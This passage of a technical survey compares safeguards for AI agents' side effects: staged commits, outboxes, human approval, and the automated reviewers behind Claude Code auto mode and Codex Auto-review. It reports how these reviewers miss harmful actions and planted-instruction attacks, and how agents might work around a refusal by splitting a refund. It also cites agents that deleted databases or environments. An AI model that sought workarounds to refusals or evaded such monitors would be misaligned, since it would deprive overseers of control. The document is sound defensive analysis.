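commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

Here *T* is the task with all its effects, *E* the external effects, *W* the local writes and *D* the deletions. *C*ₜ is the set of constraints at commit time: what the user wants, what the agent may do, and the policy in force. In words, a task may commit only if it satisfies the current constraints, all its external effects are still waiting, and Cordon can still undo all its local changes. A permission that the user withdraws while the agent is working no longer counts.

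The outage example from the first section shows why Cordon waits for the whole task.

| Step | What the agent does | What Cordon records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads an application log | A result that contains a secret key |
| 2 | Summarises the failures | A new result derived from the log |
| 3 | Writes a repair note | A file change in the private layer |
| 4 | Prepares a Slack message | An outbox entry derived from the summary |

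At the final check, Cordon follows the links from the message back to the summary and then to the log. These links connect a secret with a chat channel, so Cordon blocks the message unless somebody has authorised that channel to receive the secret. It can discard the task's changes or hold the message for approval. An approval covers only that message and channel, and only for a limited time.

Cordon's links don't depend on wording, so Cordon still detects a secret that the summary has reworded. But it may also stop a summary that says only "three timeouts at 14:05", because that too comes from the log. Chen and colleagues don't report how often such false alarms occur, but they did test whether Cordon disrupts ordinary work. On part of τ-bench, the agent succeeded in 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On part of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it succeeded in every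 task both with and without Cordon.

The main test used 45 risky workflows. In one, a routine helper command added data to a login configuration file. In another, a clean-up command deleted many files in a folder where the agent was allowed to work. An unprotected agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Adapters modelled on existing defences, such as tool rules, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only after the action had taken effect. Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect.

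The result supports checking whole tasks, but catching 45 out of 45 harmful tasks doesn't show what share the system would catch in real use. The team built the workflows around five kinds of risk that its own rules address, and the adapters only approximate the products people use. Even if the cases were a random and independent sample, a system that misses about 6% of harmful tasks could still catch all 45.

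### Delay and rollback

An unprotected agent took an average of 25.55 seconds per risky workflow. With Cordon, the average was 31.35 seconds when the tester approved every risky action and 23.64 seconds when the tester rejected them. Rejection saved time by ending the task early. An organization whose tasks are nearly all harmless would save little time this way, and its managers would take longer to respond than the few seconds that approval added in this test.

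Cordon undid a failed step in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could resume its work in all 15 trials. Chen and colleagues compared this with Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code. Git's restore and reset commands left a median of 73 differences, because Git doesn't track every file, and the agent could not resume its work in any trial. When Git's clean-up command was added, the agent could resume in 12 of 15 trials. The other three failed because of file permissions that Git didn't restore.

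Simpler designs slow each command more. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, copied a 250-megabyte project before any command that might change it and restored the copy if the command failed. Installing a package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but these times imply 39%. Copying took nearly all of the extra 1.82 seconds, so a larger project would take longer. The design also has a safety gap, because it restores the project only when a command reports an error. If a script deletes the wrong folder and exits normally, the sandbox counts it as a success and deletes the copy that could have restored the folder.

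*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the copying by saving only what has changed since the last checkpoint. The paper found that one step of a coding agent typically changes about 0.005% of the file data and 12% of the memory of running programs. DeltaBox saves both, because a program that survives a rollback may still hold the contents of a file that no longer exists. Saving a checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds and doesn't delay the agent, because it happens while the model is generating its next step. Restoring one takes 1.86 milliseconds, or 9.29 if DeltaBox uses its slower method. Two rival sandboxes took 0.8 and 1.1 seconds to save a state and 0.6 and 0.4 seconds to restore one.

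Over 100 commands, Yan's method would add about three minutes, while DeltaBox's checkpoints would add about one second of hidden work. DeltaBox is designed to let agents try many alternatives quickly, but it has no list of changes for a person to review and can't undo a write to a remote database.

The final commit is also quick when the system moves only the changes, so most users will spend longer reading the list of changes than committing them. YoloFS took an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files after a session of work on the Linux kernel, and otherwise ran about as fast as the ordinary filesystem.

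### A queued action returns no result

Like an intercepted write, a $40 refund queued in an outbox returns no refund number for the agent to put in the apology email. The agent also can't find out that the customer's card has expired, so a task can pass every check and still fail when the outbox releases its contents.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs actions immediately if they can be undone and holds back those that can't. For example, an agent booking a trip reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately and receives real confirmation numbers, because the system can cancel the bookings later. The system holds the confirmation email and tells the agent it is queued. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other reservations and discards the email. The agent can keep working with real results, but the hotel receives a reservation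 that may be cancelled, and it may charge a fee.

In a test with 500 emails from tasks that the system later aborted, *Atomix* sent none, while a method that undid completed steps but had no outbox to hold the emails sent 400. The protection depends on developers labelling each tool correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the email tool, 300 of the 500 emails went out. People often disagree when they sort tools by reversibility, so a second person should check the labels on any tool that sends money or messages.

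Releasing several effects at once is also risky because one can fail after another has gone through. If the email says "we have refunded you" and the payment company then declines the refund, the shop has sent a false message. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no program can make two independent services act together unless the services support it. The shop can release the refund first, wait for its number, and let the agent write the email as a second transaction, but then whoever approves the refund does so without seeing the email.

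### When someone else changes the same data

A private layer hides the agent's unfinished changes from colleagues, but they can still edit the real records in the meantime. Suppose the agent corrects a customer's postcode in its layer at 10:00, a colleague adds the customer's new phone number to the real record at 10:20, and a manager accepts the agent's version at 11:00. If the commit replaces the whole record, it erases the phone number, and nothing on the manager's screen shows the loss.

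Longer waits and larger batches make such conflicts more likely. If staff edit each record once every 100 working hours on average, a change to one record has about a 1% chance of a conflict during an hour's wait. For a batch of 200 records, the chance of at least one conflict is about 87%. Reviewing the batch within five minutes would cut this to about 15%.

The filesystems described above don't solve this. Brown warns that changing the lower files while an overlay is in use gives undefined behaviour. YoloFS gives each session its own view and leaves conflicts between sessions to other systems. The filesystem in *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) lets an agent try several solutions in separate branches and keeps only the first branch to commit. That works when the agent needs only one solution, but not when two people have each made a change worth keeping.

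The usual remedy is a version check, like the one for the 40 pending orders after a dry run. The system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) applies such checks to files. When it rejects an agent's outdated write, it returns the current text with the differences marked, then briefly reserves the file for that agent so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

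A shop might have a model merge the two versions, but the result can be unpredictable. *S-Bus* (2026) compared version checks with model merging on 45 pairs of conflicting edits. Version checks caught all 45 conflicts, and every retry succeeded. When GPT-4o-mini merged the same pair twice, the two results differed substantially in two thirds of cases. Merging also took nearly twice as long. A stronger model might merge more consistently, but a reviewer would still have to read the merged text because nobody has accepted that version.

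Agents can also conflict when they edit different items. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on a live Kubernetes cluster. One was to repair services that were running a faulty program image. The other was to set up a trial copy of one of those services, using whatever image the service currently had. The first agent listed the faulty services before the trial copy existed, and the second read the image before the first had repaired it. Both reported success, but the trial copy ended up running the faulty image. In the shop, one agent might correct a price while another writes a newsletter with the old price.

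To catch this, the system has to check everything the agent read as well as what it changed. Agents read widely, so many of the changes this check finds are irrelevant to the task. On ten workloads designed to produce conflicts, Lyu and colleagues found that checking all reads at commit forced an agent to start again 0.95 times per trial. The agents took longer than if they had worked one after another, and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly.

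*CoAgent* instead tells an agent when something it has read changes, and lets it decide whether to repair its work. This was 1.4 times as fast as having agents work in turn, and correctness was within 5% of that approach. However, writes take effect immediately, because the team found that a live cluster can't be copied or held back, so a reviewer can't reject them first. For our shop, which handles mostly unrelated customers, it would be simpler to check the versions of the few records each task depends on and redo the occasional task that fails.

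### Side effects that a staged commit stops, and the upkeep

No study has measured how well a staged commit handles all six classes of side effect. The table assumes a private layer for records and files, an outbox for refunds and emails, and someone who reviews both.

| Class | What a staged commit can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Local, reversible | Wrong edits and deletions, including those inside scripts | Damage that looks like part of the job |
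| 2. Shared, hard to undo | A bad bulk change, before colleagues build on it | Conflicts with newer edits, if nobody checks versions |
| 3. Compensation only | A wrong refund waiting in the outbox | Bookings that have to happen at once so the agent can continue |
| 4. Irreversible | A queued email to the wrong person | A secret that leaves through a tool outside the outbox |
| 5. Load and concurrency | Two queued refunds for one order, if the outbox looks for duplicates | A runaway file that fills the disk on which the layer is stored |
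| 6. Several harmless steps | A secret that passes through several steps of one task | Harm spread over separate tasks |

The last row matters because Cordon treats each new task as a new transaction. The thief who changes an email address on Monday and asks for a gift-card refund on Tuesday can therefore pass the check on each request.

Developers have to specify what each tool reads, what it changes and whether its effects can wait. *Atomix* needs about 17 lines of code per tool. These are easy to write, but someone has to revise them whenever a tool gains a new effect. Cordon either rejects tools that can't declare their effects or records that they have crossed its boundary. Recording keeps more tools usable, but their effects happen without waiting for a review. Part of YoloFS runs inside the Linux kernel and supports versions 6.8 and 7.0. A team that wants to use a newer version has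 to wait for a compatible release or adapt the code itself.

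## Human approval and the automated reviewers that replace it

Previews, shadow logs, staging copies and private layers all still require someone to decide whether an agent's action should take effect. With human approval, a person decides before it does. Engineers know how to build approval rules that an agent can't easily bypass, but it is harder to keep people checking. Anthropic and OpenAI now sell coding agents in which a model can make most of these decisions instead.

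### Building an approval that holds

An agent can lose an instruction to wait for approval, as Summer Yue's email agent apparently did, so the requirement belongs in the tool, not the prompt. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises putting checks next to the tool that has the side effect, because some of OpenAI's other checks run only for the first agent in a chain or the one that writes the final answer. A helper agent in the middle could issue a refund without triggering those checks.

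An approval requirement on the refund tool doesn't help if the agent can issue refunds another way. An agent with a shell and the payment company's key could send the refund request directly, much as the PocketOS agent deleted a database with a token it had found. The shop should therefore keep the key in the program that handles approvals, where the agent can't read it.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends using fixed rules to decide which actions need human approval, because a model might believe a customer message that says "routine refund, no approval needed". A rule that holds every refund over $50 applies whatever the message says. As a starting point, AWS suggests letting reads run without approval, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and setting stricter requirements for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

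The reviewer then needs to see the effect. A request that shows only `refund(order=5678, amount=40)` gives a manager almost nothing to check. A more useful request would include these facts:

| What the request shows | What the reviewer can notice |
|---|---|
| The customer, the item and the price she paid | A refund on the wrong order, or for more than the lamp cost |
| Earlier refunds and replacements on that order | A second payment for the same lamp |
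| Recent changes to the account | An email address that somebody changed yesterday |
| The recipient and full text of any email | A private detail in the message |
| What has already happened in this task | An order marked "refunded" although no money has moved |

As with a Terraform plan, the harness, not the agent, should supply these facts. AWS also wants reviewers to see the agent's reasoning. That can explain an unusual refund, but a busy manager can also be persuaded by it to approve one, so the reasoning should appear below the facts, labeled as the agent's.

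A reviewer who can only approve an action or cancel the whole task will be tempted to approve a $46 refund when $40 is due. It is better to let her change the amount, so that the harness pays $40 and tells the agent it did. If she refuses the refund, she should give a reason, or the agent may try to pay the same amount in two parts. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the guide to a Codex feature, describes an instruction after each refusal telling the agent not to seek the same result by a workaround. The agent could ignore the reason or the instruction, so the shop's harness should also add up the refunds on each order.

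An approval should cover one exact action. When a Codex user overrules a refusal, the permission applies to that action and a single retry. The shop can do the same by storing the order number, amount and recipient with the manager's answer and checking that they still match just before it pays. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine work if they have narrow limits and someone can revoke them. "Refunds up to $10 on orders less than a month old" would qualify, while "all refunds" would end human review of refunds.

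If nobody answers an approval request, the action should not happen. AWS suggests passing the request to a second reviewer and then, typically, blocking the action. A refund requested on Saturday evening may therefore wait until Monday. The harness should also tell the agent that the request expired without a decision, as Codex does when its reviewer times out. Otherwise the agent might tell the customer that the shop has refused the refund.

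### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make some changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A system that customers use was down for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported the outage in *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to the newspaper, Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer operating it, and the change didn't need a second person's approval. Its sources also described another outage involving an AI tool.

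Amazon disputes much of this. It says the event briefly interrupted one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. The service was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend. Amazon blames user error in the form of a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions), and argues that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It calls the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". In its statement, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out.

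The two accounts agree more on the remedy than on who was to blame. Both mention excessive access, and Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to production. An engineer at another company told TechTarget that neither a person nor an AI should have had that much access without such a review. The result would still have depended on what the reviewer saw. A reviewer might have approved "Update the Cost Explorer environment" but would have rejected "delete it and build it again".

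In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, Ars Technica carried a further Financial Times report, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent drew from an outdated internal wiki. By that account, having a person make the decision did not prevent the bad advice from being followed.

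### Why a 97% approval rate is hard to read

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of its coding agent's requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them.

They may well do so, but the two figures measure different things. Most commands are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. If one command in 100 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, and users who approve 97% would be refusing more than necessary. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a smaller change or a different design. Nobody knows how many of the proposals were harmful, so neither figure shows how many harmful ones people let through.

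The settings people choose are better evidence that they tire of approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 62% had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with `python`, which covers almost anything a program can do. Requiring approval for every action may therefore lead staff to turn the prompts off.

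### The study with 1,053 testers

To test whether people notice a harmful command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even when the tester approved.

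The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed. They stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Tiredness may not explain all of that fall. Testers who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than those who read, so the late group may contain more careless testers. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous commands at random. And tiredness doesn't explain why testers approved about five dangerous commands in six even early in the session.

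The study's testers differed in important ways from people who guard their own systems. The testers would have lost nothing if the command had wiped the test environment, and they may have wanted to finish. An engineer who looks after a database knows which server is live and has a strong reason to protect it. Other differences could make the engineer less careful than the testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual, and an engineer who has approved the same agent's commands for months has had far longer to form a habit of approving them. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a shop's manager would catch, though it is fair evidence that a command shown in a prompt is, by itself, a weak warning even to professionals.

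The comparison may also make auto mode look better than it is, because auto mode checks each action against what the user asked for, and a command swapped into a session at random probably has little to do with the task. Real mistakes tend to arise from the task and look like part of it. The study also gives no false-alarm figures for either side, and a reviewer who refused everything would have caught 100%.

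Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% included a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This agrees with the tester study, but users chose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

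### Older evidence from hospitals and software teams

Hospitals had the same problem when prescribing software began to interrupt doctors with warnings about allergies and drug interactions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Those rates are as hard to interpret as the 97%. When Nanji and colleagues studied outpatient prescribing in 2014, clinicians had overridden about 53% of the alerts, but expert reviewers judged roughly half of those overrides appropriate. Many of the alerts were unnecessary interruptions that distracted clinicians from useful warnings.

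Software companies have long required approval for changes to live systems, often from a manager or a committee called a change advisory board. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, surveyed thousands of people about this practice. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, reported that teams needing approval from outside the team released changes less often, took longer over each one, and restored service more slowly after a failure. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' changes. DORA's 2019 report also found no evidence that a more formal approval process was associated with fewer failures.

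Surveys can't show which came first, and a company with fragile systems may add approvals because its changes keep failing. Still, a plausible reason for the result is that a committee far from the work can't judge the details. DORA recommends review by a colleague on the team, together with automated tests. Amazon's peer review for production access fits that advice better than sign-off by senior engineers who don't know the system.

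### How automated reviewers decide

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that auto mode lets some actions through without review. These include reading and searching, which change nothing, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect through version control. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that only allows or blocks them. It first gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If the answer is to block, it looks at the same material again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs. Auto mode also suspends any rule the user has written that would let `python` or a similar program run without review.

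The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. But if the agent then cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up.

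OpenAI made the opposite choice for Auto-review. Codex works inside a sandbox, and when it asks to do something outside, a second agent reads the request along with the conversation, the tool calls and their results. The second agent can also look things up, though it seldom does. This context lets it trace the job number, but also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written.

When either reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way or asks the user. Both products limit how long this can go on.

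| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Actions that no safe list or rule covers | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Limit on refusals | Three in a row, or 20 in a session | Three in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| What happens at the limit | The user approves by hand; if no user is present, the session ends | Codex stops its current turn |

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask in the other three, so people answered three requests instead of 720.

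### What the automated reviewers miss

Both companies have measured their reviewers' errors on their own test cases.

| Reviewer | Test cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had asked | Missed 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocked 0.4% |
| Auto-review | Artificial actions that went beyond the request | Missed 9.7% |
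| Auto-review | Artificial attacks through planted instructions | Missed 0.7% |
| Auto-review | Real requests to leave the sandbox | Refused 0.9% |

The products were tested on different cases, so the table doesn't show which is better. The 17% comes from the most realistic harmful cases but is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 0.7% covers three kinds of attack. With deletions and data tampering included, Auto-review missed 9.8%, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of those cases too minor to block.

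In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has not found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixes this without drawbacks that outweigh the benefit.

Auto mode's quick stage alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 harmful actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the slower stage cuts false alarms to 0.4% but lets more harmful actions through. If an agent makes 10,000 calls, ten of them harmful, auto mode at its final rates stops about eight of the ten and wrongly blocks about 40 harmless calls, so five blocks in six are mistakes. That is tolerable because the agent usually only has to try once more after a mistaken block. At the quick stage's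 rate, there would be about 850 mistaken blocks, and people would turn the reviewer off. OpenAI also accepted more missed problems in exchange for fewer false alarms in a model that reviews code, because users bypass a check that is slow or raises too many false alarms.

Outside testers have since attacked both products. Apollo Research, a safety company, gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and withheld another. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic also paid, ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that gap came from the models. With no reviewer, the attacks worked 0.09% of the time on the Claude models and 19.03% of the time on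 GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review removed about two thirds of the successes. The scenarios began as attacks on an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the time Anthropic published the results.

Neither reviewer examines everything. Auto-review doesn't cover what happens inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model that deliberately hid its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, and they don't present auto-review as protection against such a model.

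### Whether stepping in improves the outcome

A reviewer can spot a bad action and the task can still fail. Two experiments from late 2026 measured the final result of the task. Both used models as reviewers, so they provide little direct evidence about human reviewers.

A shop can't learn whether review helps by comparing reviewed calls with unreviewed ones, because people tend to review the calls that look risky. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, avoided this by leaving the choice to chance. They gave two small agents, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, customer-service tasks from τ-bench's online shop. Each proposed tool call had a 50% chance of going to a reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, which could approve it, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. For a call with history *h*, the effect of review is

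*b*(*h*) = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *H* = *h*]

Here *Y*(1) is the outcome of the whole task if the reviewer sees the call, *Y*(0) is the outcome if the call runs directly, and E is the average. Each run shows only one of these outcomes, but with random assignment, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates the effect.

Over 2,280 runs, review made GPT-5 nano more likely to complete the task. The gain was clear for cancelling orders and changing items, but uncertain for changing a payment. Reviewing the calls that identify the customer also helped, which complicates the advice to let all reads run without review. These calls only read data, but reviewing them can stop the agent from spending the rest of the task on the wrong customer. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect of reviewing reads was close to zero, but reviewing lookups of account details still helped.

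On a second benchmark, which simulates a phone, reviewing the tool that turns a date into a timestamp raised GPT-5 nano's score by an estimated 6.9 points out of 100 (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). Across all the time and calculation tools, the estimated gain was 1.8 points, and the true gain may be zero. Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 overlapping groups of tools, so about one group would appear to benefit by chance even if review had no effect. They suggest using these estimates to choose which tools to test further.

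*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) simulates a retailer whose agents issue refunds, cancel orders, adjust stock and send emails. Five models supervised recorded runs. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor saw the run so far and could let the action proceed or replace it, with one replacement allowed per run. Canale and Soulis then restored the simulation to the point of the replacement, carried out the new action and let the agent finish five times. They also let the agent finish five times from its original action, because agents sometimes recover unaided. If four of five attempts succeed after the replacement and one of five after the original, the supervisor has raised the success rate by 60 percentage points.

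Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure. The supervisors stepped in on at least 59 of these but raised the success rate on those runs by only 30.6 to 45.5 points. A catch rate alone would greatly overstate their performance, because they often intervened without helping. They also interrupted between one and eight of the 25 good runs, with almost no effect on the result. After deducting five points for each interruption, the net gain averaged over all 87 runs was 18.1 to 29.1 points.

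The balance would be different in a real shop, because most of its tasks go right. The supervisor with the highest net gain interrupted two of the 25 good runs. At that rate, it would interrupt about 80 of every 1,000 good tasks, and if a person had to answer each time, those customers would wait unnecessarily.

GPT-6.1 Sol was a far better supervisor with hindsight. When it saw a complete run and knew that the run had failed, its single correction added 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 when it worked live on the same runs. During live supervision, it tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, after which the agent could still make its original mistake. Canale and Soulis found no clear gap between hindsight and live supervision for the other three models they tested in both roles. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with downloadable weights, ranked second of the five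 live supervisors, with no statistically significant difference from the first, so a team may not need an expensive model for live supervision.

### What a person still adds

Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, although its own study found that people missed most dangerous commands. The advice is about a different kind of review, in which someone who knows the system carefully reads a few important requests. No published study seems to have measured how much such reviewers catch.

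Some of Anthropic's customers already divide the work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and verifies each call when he works on live infrastructure. At Garner Health, an engineering manager has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Anthropic chose these stories for its own website, so they show what careful users do but don't measure how well these precautions work.

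The best argument for approval is that people know things no test contains. A manager may remember that the customer phoned this morning and accepted a new lamp in place of a refund. The database has no record of the call, so a preview, a staging copy and a classifier would all let the refund through. A person can also settle what the user meant, which is the most common source of auto mode's errors. Approval also makes a named person responsible for the decision. AWS recommends recording who approved each action and when, and the engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens."

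Critics reply that frequent approval becomes a habit, and AWS also warns of rubber-stamp approvals. Accountability then becomes a formality, because the manager named in the log had no real chance to check. The tester study supports the critics where requests are frequent and technical, but it is much weaker evidence about a manager who sees five refunds a day, each with its order history.

### Which side effects an approval stops, and what it costs

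Like the earlier tables, this one is based on judgment, not measured catch rates. It assumes that the request shows the facts listed above and that the reviewer reads them.

| Class | What an attentive reviewer can stop | What gets past the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Local, reversible | An edit to a file that the task doesn't concern | Damage inside a script that the request doesn't describe |
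| 2. Shared, hard to undo | A merge of two customers she knows to be different people | Changes that colleagues make after she approves |
| 3. Compensation only | A refund for a lamp that the shop has already replaced | A plausible amount that she doesn't compare with the order |
| 4. Irreversible | An email to the wrong person | A private detail deep in a long message |
| 5. Load and concurrency | Two requests for the same order, if she sees both | Collisions between actions that different people approve |
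| 6. Several harmless steps | A gift-card refund soon after a change of address | Steps that run without approval or go to different reviewers |

The main drawback of human approval is the time it takes. If the shop handles 200 tickets a day and the agent makes three changes on each, approving every change at 15 seconds each takes two and a half hours, and the reviewer reaches her fiftieth prompt within the first 15 minutes. If only 60 refunds need approval, she can spend a full minute on each and finish in an hour. The customer's wait depends more on how soon somebody opens the request than on the minute spent reviewing it, so the shop needs a rota for evenings and weekends.

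An automated reviewer doesn't need a staff rota, but the tokens it uses cost money. Someone still has to specify which addresses and services the shop trusts, and check the reviewer's refusals for signs that the rules are wrong. When a routine action keeps triggering reviews, OpenAI advises widening the sandbox slightly to include it instead of instructing the reviewer to approve it every time. Whenever a developer adds a tool, someone also has to decide whether its actions need approval and what the approval request should show.

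## Comparing the safeguards and deciding which are worth their cost

Whether reviewing refunds for an hour a day is worthwhile depends on what the reviews prevent. The table compares the five safeguards, assuming that the shop builds each one well and that someone examines what it shows. "Good" means that a safeguard should stop most harm in a class, "partial" that it should stop some common forms, and "poor" that it stops little. Shadow execution counts as stopping harm if it reveals a fault in time for a developer to fix it. The ratings are judgments, because no published study has tested all five on the same harmful actions.

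| | Dry run | Shadow execution | Staging environment | Staged commit | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | High for a built-in preview, low for a model's prediction | High until the agent and staff first differ | Medium, and falling as the copy ages | High for files and records, low for queued outside effects | Depends on what the request shows |
| Maintenance cost | Low, or medium if the shop writes its own previews | Medium while the run lasts | High | Medium | Low for software, high for staff |
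| Delay per action | Milliseconds to seconds | None | None if the shop tests only before release, otherwise minutes | Usually under a second, plus the review | Seconds to days |
| Delay before launch | Days | Weeks | Weeks to build, then hours per version | Days to weeks | Days |
| 1. Local, reversible | Good | Partial | Good | Good | Poor |
| 2. Shared, hard to undo | Good | Partial | Partial | Good | Partial |
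| 3. Compensation only | Partial | Partial | Partial | Good if the effect can wait | Good |
| 4. Irreversible | Partial | Poor | Partial | Good if the effect can wait | Partial |
| 5. Load and concurrency | Poor | Partial | Partial | Partial | Poor |
| 6. Several harmless steps | Poor | Poor | Partial | Good within one task | Partial if the request shows the history |

### Entries that a reader may dispute

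The agent's actions run in both staging and a staged commit, but staging has a lower fidelity rating because it has to reproduce the live data that a staged commit works on. Ish-Shalom (2023), in *You don't have a production environment*, argues that accurate copies become unaffordable as systems grow, because their state is spread over databases, caches, customers' devices and the network. He knows of no company that has accurately reproduced its outside services, fixed data and network layout.

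Ish-Shalom would instead test inside the live system, in an isolated account called a tenant. The shop could create an invented customer whose orders the agent may change. This test would use the live code and settings, so there would be no separate copy to keep in sync. But a test refund would go through the real payment company, which would charge its usual fees, and a flaw in the isolation could expose real customers. He also warns that tenants are hard to add to a system whose designers didn't plan for them.

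Staged commits have the best ratings, but most of the evidence comes from tests designed by the systems' developers. The ratings also assume that every tool sends its effects through the private layer or the outbox. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability. For the same reason, adding tools to an agent often would raise the cost of a staged commit from medium to high.

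Approval is rated "poor" for local changes because file edits are so frequent that people stop reading the requests, and because the requests often don't show what an edit will do. Zhong and colleagues traced 31 of their 290 reports of file damage partly to approval requests that showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Human approval is rated "partial" for harm built from several steps because reviewers can stop some of it when they see the earlier steps, though they usually see only the last one. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* with 80 unpaid volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an agent. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent has put raw invoice rows in the attached file. The request looks harmless by itself because the recipient and the tool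 are both permitted. Volunteers who saw a full log stopped 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps. Those who saw the same facts organized around the steps' combined effect stopped 73%, but with only 20 people seeing each version, the difference could be due to chance. Each group missed 7 of 30 violations in which the link ran across several steps.

### Two kinds of delay

A shadow run delays the launch of each version of the agent once, while an approval rule delays every action it covers while it is in force. The shop can make up for the launch delay over months of use, but the total delay from approvals grows with the number of actions.

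Most published waiting times come from code review. The *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) from LinearB, which sells software that measures such delays, covers 8.1 million pull requests (proposed code changes) from about 4,800 teams. At the 75th percentile, a change made by an agent waited 1,055 minutes (17.6 hours) for review to begin, compared with 201 minutes for one written without AI. The review then took 382 minutes, compared with 252. Agents' changes were also larger (293 lines against 157), which may explain part of the wait.

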